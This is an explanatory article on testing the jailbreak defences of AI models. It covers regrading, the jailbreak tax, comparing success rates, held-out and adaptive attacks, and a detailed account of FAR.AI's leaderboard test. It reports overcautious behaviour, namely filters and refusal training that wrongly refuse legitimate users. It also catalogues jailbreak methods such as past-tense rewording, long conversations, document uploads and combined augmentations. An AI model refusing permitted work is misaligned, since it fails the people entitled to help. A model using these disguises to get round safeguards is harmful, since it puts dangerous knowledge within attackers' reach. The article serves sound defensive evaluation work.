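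The best check is blind regrading, in which an expert scores a sample of answers without knowing the first verdict, the model or the attack. The sample must include answers the first grader marked as failures. Suppose the first grader counts 50 successes in 1,000 attempts. An expert regrades all 50 and rejects five, then regrades 190 of the 950 failures and finds four successes. That suggests about 20 missed successes among all 950, so the estimated success rate rises from 5% to 6.5%. Regrading only the 50 apparent successes would have lowered the estimate to 4.5%.

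### Whether a jailbroken answer is still useful

Even when a disguised request gets an answer, the disguise may have made that answer worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, after the title of a 2025 paper by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues. Anthropic measured it on Claude Opus 4 for two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Without an attack, the model correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. With the attacks, it scored 32.3% and 49%.

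The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. One attack preserved about 15% of the model's ability above that level, and the other preserved about half. An attacker using the first would get many wrong answers and might not notice. A rubric catches some of this loss of ability, because missing facts lower the score. But if the rubric only rewards correct items, a recipe with every right ingredient and one disastrous extra step can still get full marks.

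The jailbreak tax is a poor reason to dismiss a break. Anthropic points out that the loss varied widely between the two attacks, so attackers can probably find others that reduce the model's performance less. Claude Opus 4 dates from 2025, and a stronger model may handle the same disguise better, or may still be capable enough to be dangerous after a similar loss. The tester has to measure the loss again for each model and attack.

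To do this, the tester can apply the same disguise to harmless questions with known answers. The questions should resemble the forbidden task. If an attacker wants a long recipe, testing with harmless long recipes is more informative than using multiple-choice questions, because a model that can still pick the right option may lose track of a 20-step procedure.

### Why success rates from different tests are hard to compare

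Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the tests measure it accurately. They discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another against the same model. The researchers collected 392 answers per request for the first method and checked the most promising one, but generated only one answer per request for the second. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the figures don't show which method works better.

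Many published success rates are the share of requests that succeeded at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 cake questions ten times and gets 30 successes, each on a different question. The success rate is 3% by attempt and 30% by question.

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to make a model comply. Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, 50 times each, with the model set to give highly random answers. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries. The graders differed, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the best method may have added little to repetition alone. A tester who reports the best of 50 tries with a jailbreak should therefore also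 report the best of 50 tries with the plain request.

Models can also rank differently when tested with single prompts than with conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study of 15 commercial models by Cisco, which sells security products. The attack success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest in conversations, about 8%. A buyer who compared only the single-prompt scores would have passed over the model that best resisted persistent attackers.

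A model's settings also affect its results. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a conversation success rate of 88% in its default mode, and roughly half that with reasoning switched on. These scores are out of date because developers have since released newer models, but a current test still has to report its settings.

Anthropic's November paper also argues against relying on single prompts. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, quotes its warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends having an AI model play the user and react to each reply. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is closer to how people extract information, but a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. A success rate over 20 messages is therefore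 not comparable with one over five, so the report needs to state the message limit.

Even careful reports can be hard to compare, because each developer chooses its own questions and thresholds. GovAI notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and recommends shared benchmarks. These would help, but their questions can end up in training data, so testers would also need unpublished questions.

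### Refusals of legitimate requests

A filter that blocks every message stops all jailbreaks but makes the product unusable. A success rate therefore means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. Testers can compare defences fairly by setting each one to the same refusal rate before attacking it. Anthropic did this for the first two versions of its defence, adjusting the filters to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

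On the company's own traffic, the four versions refused 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050% of requests, in the order of their development. The production version, the most robust of the four, refused only one request in 2,000, slightly more than the two versions before it.

A low average rate of wrongful refusals across all traffic can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose a million customers each send one message and the filters wrongly refuse 500. If all 500 come from a group of 5,000 professional bakers, the filters have refused one baker in ten. Experts therefore need to write a second set of requests that are legitimate but close to the forbidden subject, such as how to make an orange cake or whether lemon icing contains nuts. GovAI recommends that developers report false-positive rates on harmless requests alongside the performance of their safeguards.

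A set of forbidden requests can't be used to measure the rate of wrongful refusals, because refusing those requests is correct. *Who Judges the Judges?* has no dedicated set of harmless requests. It counts safe answers that contain typical refusal words, but warns readers not to treat the result as a rate of wrongful refusals.

Counting refusals also misses answers that are polite but useless. Testers can use the rubric method to find these too. If an orange cake recipe from the defended product has only half the detail of the unprotected model's, the safeguards have made the product worse for a legitimate customer, even though the logs contain no refusal.

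## Choosing attacks the defence was not trained on

After choosing the harmful requests, the tester has to decide how to disguise them. The developer has probably already trained its defence on published jailbreaks, which are the obvious source of disguises. Suppose a filter has learned from 10,000 English messages that ask for the lemon cake recipe, many of them presented as a scene in a play. If it blocks another play that asks for the recipe, it may have learned to recognise requests for the recipe, or only to recognise plays. Testing it with more plays can't show which, so a low attack success rate would partly reflect the filter's memory of its training messages.

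An attack is outside a defence's training domain if it differs from the developer's training examples in a way that could change the defence's decision. This doesn't depend on the attack's age. A trick published years ago is outside the domain if the developer never trained on it or anything like it, and a new play is still inside the domain of a filter trained on plays. The boundary is a matter of degree, since a poem is closer to a play than a photograph is.

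### Finding out what the developer used

The quickest way to find out what the defence was trained on is to ask the developer, and the contract can require an answer. The tester needs to know which harms, languages and formats the training examples covered and which published attacks they included. The developer should also say which examples it used to set the score at which the filter blocks a message, because an attack used for tuning is no longer held out. Any attack the developer has since patched is no longer held out either.

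Research papers are the next best source, and the training method of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is unusually well documented. Anthropic gave a model without safeguards the constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The model wrote requests on those subjects, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed accidental refusals. Anthropic made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, varying the hidden instructions given to the model, applying known jailbreak techniques and combining these changes. It also had a model use descriptions of known techniques to write new attacks, some very long and some spread over several messages. Finally, it added harmless material so that the classifiers would learn what to let through.

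A tester who had read only the constitution might have picked translations and long conversations as unfamiliar attacks, although the training data already contained both. Even reading the paper would not have been enough to identify which attacks were unfamiliar, because Anthropic left out some details to protect the system.

An uninvited tester may have nobody to ask which attacks the defence was trained on. It is then safest to assume the developer knew every attack published before it released the defence, and to count as held out only attacks the tester has invented or substantially changed.

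#### Anthropic's own held-out test

Anthropic also tested a chemical-weapons version of the filters on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and text changes that it had left out of the training examples. Some were new, and others were designed to get past such filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 95% of the attempts with the filters and 14% without them. No single text change got answers to all ten target questions.

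This is good evidence that the filters had learned more than the surface features of their examples, but the attempts were not entirely unfamiliar, because they were new only to the input filter. The output filter reads answers, and the answer to a strangely worded request can look like any other harmful answer. The output filters did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. Anthropic suggests that some of the unusual disguises also damaged the answers and made them look more suspicious.

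The tuning is another reason for caution, because Anthropic set the blocking thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in its jailbreak collection while limiting wrongful refusals. If that collection included the held-out attempts, they influenced the defence. Testing on a fixed set of attempts also can't establish what determined people will find. In the public demonstration in February 2025, for example, participants found a universal jailbreak.

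In later tests, Anthropic found two classes of attack that the first generation of filters handled badly. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent text, so that the input filter did not recognise it. They could also get an answer that made sense only alongside the question, which the output filter was not given. The single filter that replaced the pair checked the question and answer together, but it was Anthropic's standard input filter and had no special training for this. Attackers still found fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per query, which suggests, though from few cases, that the earlier filters failed partly because of what text each was given. A tester should therefore ask how the defence is designed as well as what it was trained on.

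### Ways an attack can be unfamiliar

| Difference from the training examples | In the cake example | What a success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Harm domain | A request for a chocolate cake recipe, which is also forbidden | The filter learned about lemons, not forbidden recipes |
| Language or encoding | A request in Welsh or in altered spelling | The filter relies on English words |
| Text or image | A photograph of a handwritten request | The filters check images less well than text |
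| Conversation length | A chat that reaches the recipe after 30 messages | The filter loses track of how the messages fit together |
| Input channel | A request inside an uploaded document | Documents reach the model by a less protected route |
| Weakness relied on | A request that appeals to a supposed professional need, where training covered only disguised wording | The model gives too much weight to claims it can't check |
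| Static or adaptive | A request the tester revises after each refusal | The fixed attacks narrowly missed a gap |

The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend heavily on the harm domain. Davies reports that his team at AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. He attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting a few subjects. A ten-minute jailbreak counts against the defence only if the developer claims to cover that subject, so the tester should check the claim before spending hours on it.

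Conversation length matters because filters differ in how much text they check. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, distinguishes those that check word fragments, those that check a whole input or output, and those that consider the dialogue history. An attack spread over 30 messages tests whether the filter can connect them.

The input channel matters more now that models use websites and files. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker controls pop-ups and the appearance of web pages, but not the user's task or the defence. These attacks are prompt injections, but a jailbreaker can also put a request outside the chat box.

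Attacks can differ from the training examples in several ways at once. If a photograph of a request in Welsh gets the recipe, the tester doesn't know whether the language or the photograph was responsible, so it helps to change one thing at a time before combining changes. Anthropic recommends including combinations in a test because they are more likely to succeed. But even with only two options for each of the seven differences, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A 200-hour test would leave about an hour and a half for each, so the tester has to choose which ones to try.

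### How far safety training carries over

Refusal training often works on harmful requests the model has never seen, but sometimes fails after a trivial change of wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, but with 20 rewordings of each, the attack succeeded at least once for 88%. Repetition explains only part of the difference, because a single rewording succeeded for 57%. The 20-attempt figure was 65% and 73% according to two other graders.

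The same paper shows that testing with only a familiar attack can make a model look much safer than it is. The researchers also tried an older published attack, which adds a string of gibberish to the request. By one grader's count, the old attack and the rewording each succeeded for 47% of requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the newer GPT-4o, the old attack succeeded for 1% and the rewording for 65%.

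Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse reworded versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When the reworded requests made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero, so the training carried over to new requests in the same form. But the share of harmless borderline requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 3% to 22%. When the reworded requests made up 2% of the data, wrongful refusals rose only to 6%, but the attack still worked for 24% of requests.

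Newer models have shown the same weakness. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, which OpenAI (2025) calls the first exercise of its kind. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were particularly vulnerable to past-tense requests, a year after the attack was published. In the magazine's example, the models described how people had promoted racism in the past. A historian might have a good reason to ask about that, so how serious such a result is depends on how the test defines a successful attack.

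Separate filters can have similar problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best filter on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91% of them correctly but only 34% of the new ones.

Young's gaps may partly reflect differences between the public and new prompts. The public set included 500 harmless conversations, which a lax filter gets right by letting them through. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B appeared to fall from 51% on the public set to 25% on the new one. But Young's totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so there may have been no fall. Qwen3Guard still fell from about 90% to about a third. That fall can't be attributed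 entirely to unfamiliar disguises, because the new prompts also contained different requests. One was a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider legitimate.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) avoids this problem by using the same requests throughout. It tested an earlier Llama Guard model on 100 unsafe requests, first in plain form and then with each disguised in three ways the filter had not been trained on. The filter blocked 72% of the plain requests, 50% of those in a fixed template, 20% of those disguised as computer code and 12% of the encoded ones. This is better evidence that the disguises caused the failures. But the experiment tested only the filter, and a main model might not have understood some of the requests that got through.

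These results suggest that safety training carries over less reliably when a request's form is new than when only its content is. Anthropic's filters became more robust as it trained them on more kinds of text change, and larger input filters had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks. Each developer still has to show that its own defence works against attacks it was not trained on.

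### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack from a family the defence was not trained on tests whether the defence can detect something new. But if the attack fails, a slightly different version might have worked. An adaptive attacker looks for that version by revising the attack after each response.

Even a defence trained on attacks can do much worse against an adaptive attacker than on a fixed benchmark. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injections. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an adaptive search. They also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence trained in a similar way. They think training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't carry over to attackers who adapt. The approach that worked for image classifiers was to generate new attacks against the current version throughout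 training, but this protected only against the kinds of attack used.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that such training stays brittle when its examples cover too few attack strategies. In that study, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences, including MetaSecAlign, that had done well on a static benchmark. Nasr and colleagues' much higher figure for MetaSecAlign shows that an adaptive success rate depends on the attacker and the set-up as well as the defence. A report therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker had and what feedback they received. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, for example, attackers had up to ten rounds.

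That benchmark also includes transferred attacks, which the attacker develops against one system and then uses unchanged on another. These are useful in a jailbreak test because the risk of an account ban gives attackers a reason to practise on something other than the real product. If an attack developed on a freely available model also works on the product, bans offer little protection against it.

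Software can do much of the work of adapting attacks to a defence, but people should do some of it. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their contest succeeded 100% of the time, helped by their large number. Research on layered defences, including STACK and boundary-point jailbreaking, also implies that tests of products with several filters should include adaptive attacks.

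Adaptive attacks can't replace a varied set of static ones, though. A tester who starts with English messages and keeps improving them may never try a photograph. Static attacks are also easier to repeat on the next version of the defence, so testers can measure the change.

### An invented portfolio for 200 hours

The following example and its results are invented. A developer has trained a defence on single English text messages that ask for the lemon cake recipe. It claims that ordinary customers can't get any forbidden cake recipe from its product, which accepts text in many languages, images, documents and voice messages. An outside team has 200 hours to test this claim.

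The team starts with the differences in the table above and removes attacks that an ordinary customer couldn't carry out, such as changing the model's weights. The team can check for omissions using a published taxonomy, such as the one FAR.AI uses for its leaderboard.

| Attack family | Reason for including it | Share of the 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single English messages about lemon cake | Known attacks, for comparison | 30 hours (15%) |
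| Single English messages about chocolate cake | Same form, but a harm missing from the training | 10 hours (5%) |
| Other languages | Many customers don't write in English | 20 hours (10%) |
| Encodings and altered spelling | Easy for an amateur to try | 20 hours (10%) |
| Long conversations | The training covered only single messages | 40 hours (20%) |
| Images | The training covered only text | 15 hours (7.5%) |
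| Uploaded documents | A separate route into the model | 15 hours (7.5%) |
| Voice messages | Kept back from the developer for the retest | 10 hours (5%) |
| Adaptive attacks on whatever looks weakest | A determined customer would learn from refusals | 40 hours (20%) |

The team gives long conversations more time because each attempt takes longer. It runs the adaptive attacks last, when it can use the other results to decide where to look. The team could get its known attacks from the developer's training examples or from a public library. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from the Chinese company Tencent that has more than 26 ways of transforming a request.

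For each static family, the team makes 200 attempts on the product and another 200 on a version without safeguards. The last column shows how much the safeguards reduce the success rate:

share blocked = 1 − (success rate with safeguards ÷ success rate without safeguards)

| Attack family | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known English messages | 80% | 2% | 98% |
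| Chocolate cake | 80% | 18% | 78% |
| Other languages | 75% | 6% | 92% |
| Encodings and altered spelling | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Long conversations | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| Images | 40% | 8% | 80% |
| Uploaded documents | 75% | 55% | 27% |
| Voice messages | 60% | 12% | 80% |

A summary of the results might read: "The defence stops nearly all the attacks it was trained on. It works well against attacks in other languages but less well against attacks about another cake. It stops only half the long conversations that would otherwise work, and most uploaded documents get through. Encoded requests rarely produce a recipe, mainly because the model can't read them. After 31 hours of adaptive work, we found one method, using documents, that gets the model to answer seven of our eight questions about the lemon cake."

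The results for known attacks help the team interpret the other figures. Without them, the 55% for documents might mean that the defence is weak against everything. Because the defence blocks nearly all the known messages, the team can tell the developer that the weakness lies in how it handles documents.

### Reporting the gap

The gap between known and held-out attacks is a simple subtraction:

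gap = success rate of held-out attacks − success rate of known attacks

The difference is 55% − 2% = 53 percentage points for documents, but only three points for encodings. The small difference for encodings offers little reassurance, because these attacks rarely work even without safeguards. If a future model reads encoded text better, the same filter could let through many more recipes. The team therefore needs success rates both with and without safeguards. Anthropic addressed this problem in its own jailbreak collection by removing attempts that failed on a model without safeguards.

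The report should give a success rate for each attack family, because a tester could raise or lower a single average substantially by adding easy or hard families. Across the seven held-out families, 278 of 1,400 attempts succeeded, or about 20%. Without documents and long conversations, the average for the same defence would be about 10%.

Small gaps also need careful interpretation. The gap for other languages is four points, or 12 successes against 4, and part of that could be chance. A small gap can also accompany poor overall performance. In Young's comparison, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but it classified only 56% of the public prompts correctly and wrongly refused about a quarter of the harmless ones.

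The adaptive result should stay separate from these averages. The team revised its attack until something worked, so the share of failed attempts is a poor measure of the final method. The useful facts are how long the team took to find that method and how many questions it gets the model to answer.

### Fairness and realism

A developer can fairly object to a test if the attack falls outside its claim, but not just because the defence was never meant to handle that attack. If the developer had promised to protect only the lemon cake, the chocolate cake results would belong in a separate note. But its claim covers every customer, and customers can upload documents whether or not the developer trained the filter on them, so attacks that use uploaded documents are a fair test.

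Some unfamiliar attacks are unrealistic. They might need equipment the attacker couldn't afford, or produce answers too garbled to use. The limits on money, skill and time in the developer's claim help exclude unaffordable attacks, and the rule for success should exclude those that produce unusable answers.

However, unfamiliar attacks in general are a normal part of real use. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks that circulated between February and December 2023. A filter trained on the first month's attacks missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The study assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter, so ordinary changes in popular jailbreaks were enough to weaken it. The filter still caught more than nine in ten, which is a reason to keep known attacks in the portfolio, since a defence that fails against them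 is vulnerable even if nobody invents new ones.

### After the developer has seen the attacks

Once the tester discloses a portfolio, the developer can train on every attack in it, so the exact messages are largely useless for retesting. If the hypothetical developer adds all 200 document attempts to its training data and blocks every one next month, nobody will know whether it has fixed how its defence handles documents or only trained it to recognise those 200 files.

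The families last longer. The past-tense attack still worked on some leading models a year after publication, even though its inventors had shown how to train against it. Piet and colleagues found that retraining a filter every week on its own verdicts cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with no new human labels. This worked because most jailbreaks changed slowly. Such retraining fails when an attack is completely new, and a separate monitoring method caught some attacks that the retrained filter had missed.

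The disclosed attacks become known attacks in the next test, where the tester can use them to check whether an old weakness has returned. For the held-out part, the tester needs new examples from the disclosed families and at least one family the developer hasn't seen. In the invented test, the unseen family is voice messages. If the developer repairs its handling of documents and the success rate for voice attacks also falls, the repair probably works beyond the disclosed examples. If the voice rate stays at 12%, the developer may have fixed only what it was shown.

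Keeping a family of attacks back leaves the weakness it exploits open. A 12% success rate for single cake questions may be tolerable for a few weeks. But if the reserved family yields a universal jailbreak for something dangerous on a product already on sale, the tester has to report it at once and reserve a different family.

### Testers who think like the developer

An outside team can be contractually independent and still choose the same attacks the developer would have chosen. Both may have read the same papers, used the same public libraries and hired from the same few research groups. Anthropic's training included attacks written from descriptions of known techniques. A team that took its supposedly unfamiliar attacks from the same literature would get a low success rate and might wrongly conclude that the defence works against new attacks.

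In the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's tests found a weakness in models that Anthropic had already released, which shows the value of testing by another team. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore every productive test idea. But two large AI companies probably share more habits with each other than with a fraudster or a chemistry teacher. A better mix of testers would include people who work in other languages, specialists in the harmful subject, and people who have broken other kinds of security.

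The order of work matters too. If the team reads the developer's list of known weaknesses first, it may spend its time on variations of them. Two groups of testers can instead write their own lists of attack families before seeing each other's or the developer's. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from two separate catches:

estimated total = families on list A × families on list B ÷ families on both lists

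If one group lists 12 families, the other lists 10 and eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The groups have found 14 different families, so they seem to have missed only one. But the formula assumes that the lists are independent. If both groups drew on the same papers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. A large overlap is a reason to bring in someone with a different background before the 200 hours begin.

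## A published test worked through from start to finish

FAR.AI's July 2026 test, which produced the first edition of its AI Security Leaderboard, is a useful example because its method is public. FAR.AI compared models from four developers through the interfaces that paying customers use, without the developers' collaboration. It therefore worked without filter scores or unprotected versions of the models, and the developers could have changed their defences during the test.

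The main comparison covered Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues, who ran the test for FAR.AI, also attacked three older models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI tested a claim it wrote itself. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, requires a model to resist known or easily discovered jailbreaks when users seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Some developers already stop these attacks with publicly described defences, so FAR.AI reasons that the others could do the same. A model that fails lacks protection that some of its competitors have. Familiar attacks are suitable for testing this claim, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the standard, and only unfamiliar attacks can show whether its defences cope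 with something new.

### Two sets of 180 requests

The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (counted as one), explosives, and cyber. Each set had 36 requests per domain.

The first set, DeepHarm, contains technical questions whose answers would be harmful whatever the user's intentions. FAR.AI divided each domain into six subjects and had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, write 15 candidate requests for each subject, or 450 in all. The model then rewrote them to remove stated motives and wording that suggested an innocent use. Three other open-weight models rated the rewritten requests, because commercial models often refused to rate them. FAR.AI's staff chose six requests per subject.

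Two outside specialists then reviewed each of the 180 requests. They judged whether the request made scientific sense, whether the answer would do harm beyond any ordinary use, and whether someone could reword the request innocently without changing its substance. FAR.AI revised the requests that fell short. The specialists mostly agreed, except about chemistry and explosives, where a procedure may also have industrial or teaching uses. Some successes in those two domains may therefore be less serious than they look.

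The second set, Propensity, contains broader questions that make the harmful purpose obvious. FAR.AI adapted part of it from an earlier collection and used AI models to write and check the rest. No outside specialist reviewed it.

To count as universal, a jailbreak had to succeed on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on all 36 requests in one set still needed 18 successes in the other, so no attack could qualify by handling only one kind of request.

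FAR.AI also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 DeepHarm requests, seven of them radiological or nuclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any Propensity request. Nearly all the later successes therefore needed a jailbreak, although a few of Grok 4.5's might have come from repetition alone.

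FAR.AI also asked the models whether each request was harmful, and they classified almost every request as harmful. This is weaker evidence for Fable 5 than for the others, because FAR.AI counted a blocked question as a "harmful" verdict, and Fable 5's interface had blocked every plain request before the model could reply. Fable 5's unanimous verdicts may therefore reflect only the filter.

### Building 1,500 attacks from 67 components

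FAR.AI sorted its attack components by the role they play:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request.
- 21 augmentations make the model more likely to comply, but don't contain the request.
- 17 transformations change the form of the text or turn it into another medium.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply.

Most of the attack ideas came from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI devised a few itself. FAR.AI rewrote the published ones because developers tend to patch their systems against exact copies of popular attacks.

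Each attack combined one core strategy with a selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. Using more than one transformation tended to make the message unreadable to the model. Even with these limits, more than 100 million combinations were possible.

FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies, or about 43 for each. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500, also spread evenly, so the red-teamer's skill went into choosing what to add to each core strategy, such as augmentations that had worked before.

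In an interview summarised in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave says that many of the most effective techniques are closer to tricking a gullible person than to a technical exploit. Almost none work alone. A developer that tests its defence against each technique separately could therefore conclude that the defence is safe when it is still vulnerable to combinations.

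### Three rounds of screening

Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million conversations. FAR.AI instead dropped weak attacks early, judging each attack separately for every model and domain.

| Round | Requests per domain | Successes needed to continue or qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 that were not in round 1 | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

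The first round took 240,000 conversations, a ninth of the full number. The obvious risk of such a short screen is that it throws out a good attack after a few unlucky results. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 75% of requests, and its results on different requests are independent. Its chance of at least four successes in eight is:

1 − (0.25⁸ + 8 × 0.75 × 0.25⁷ + 28 × 0.75² × 0.25⁶ + 56 × 0.75³ × 0.25⁵) ≈ 97%

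The terms in brackets are the chances of zero, one, two and three successes. An attack that succeeds on only 10% of requests would pass about once in 200 tries, so the screen removes most of the bad attacks and keeps most of the good ones. The 75% attack would also pass the second round more than 99% of the time. Its chance of passing the third round is only about 56%, because its true success rate equals the threshold.

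Real results aren't fully independent, because an attack may work well on some subjects within a domain and badly on others. Eight requests can easily overrepresent the hard subjects. Timm and colleagues describe the final threshold as "greater than 75%" in one place and at least 75% in another. The two versions differ by one request out of 72, which could decide a borderline case.

### How accurate the graders were

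Some models now respond to dangerous requests with a friendly, harmless answer. Such a model might recommend a bakery when asked for the forbidden lemon cake recipe. A grader that only checked for refusals would count that answer as a success for the attacker.

FAR.AI had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini score each response on how far it complied, how relevant it was to the original request, and how much of a rubric of harmful details it covered. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1 for compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 for the rubric. The rubrics came from answers by the jailbroken DeepSeek model, since FAR.AI had no unprotected versions of the models under test.

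Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses by hand. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chosen so that the automated graders had passed about half. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The labellers rechecked the 84 responses on which people and graders disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. In the final count, the graders:

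- agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of responses
- wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks (8 of 354)
- missed 23.6% of the real successes (58 of 246).

The recheck turned 18 disagreements into agreements, which raised the agreement rate above the original 86%. It could not have lowered the rate, because nobody rechecked the responses on which people and graders had agreed.

The missed successes matter a great deal when an attack needs 75% to qualify. If the error rates in the sample held for every attack, an attack that always worked would get an average score of only 76.4%. The true success rate needed for an average score of 75% would be:

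(0.75 − 0.023) ÷ (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 98%

Our attack with a true rate of 75% would score about 58% on average. Its chance of passing the first round would fall from 97% to about 79%, and it would almost never pass the third. These corrections are rough because FAR.AI selected most of the sample based on the graders' own verdicts, so the miss rate may be quite different for the responses to one strong attack. Still, the published counts are probably too low.

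In biology, the graders missed 20 of 60 real successes. At that rate, even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify as universal. These misses can't fully explain why biology looked safer than other domains, because expert-built attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 under the same rules. They are still a reason to be cautious about a count of zero universal jailbreaks in biology.

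The evidence for the models that passed has a bigger gap. The 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes, so FAR.AI couldn't measure how often its graders would miss one on such models. Any successes against them might also look different, for example because a partly effective defence had removed some details.

### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks |
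|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had none, so the result for Anthropic and OpenAI did not depend on one lucky release.

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to become universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also worked in more domains at once. But they didn't reveal new kinds of weakness. Across the ten combinations of the two models and five domains, the success rates of the two sets of attacks followed nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means exactly the same order). A developer could therefore find its weakest domains with a cheap random search before it pays an expert.

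FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), combines the results of the two searches and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of these share most of their components, so one fix could stop dozens of them. None of the 1,500 attacks reached the threshold for a universal jailbreak on either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The press release overstates this result by saying that the two models "did not fail once", because GPT-5.6 Sol answered one cyber request in the checks without any jailbreak.

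The differences between domains may be the most useful finding for the developers that did badly. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four main models. All four interfaces had blocked at least 80% of the plain biological requests before the model replied. But Gemini's interface blocked none of the plain requests about explosives, cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons, and left it to the model to refuse them.

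According to Cognitive Revolution, Gleave's explanation is that companies started with biology and need about a year to get such safeguards ready. He also thinks harmful questions are easier to tell from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry. Both explanations are plausible. If the first is right, Google and SpaceXAI already know how to build the protection but have not yet extended it.

A newer model wasn't always safer. Grok 4.5 had no universal biological jailbreaks, while Grok 4.3 had ten with expert-built attacks. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

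Without an attack, the models refused every request that stated a harmful purpose. Once an attack had got past the safeguards, those requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones.

### Where the prices come from

FAR.AI's best-known figures are the prices of a universal jailbreak, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They are simple averages:

average cost = spending on the random search ÷ universal jailbreaks found

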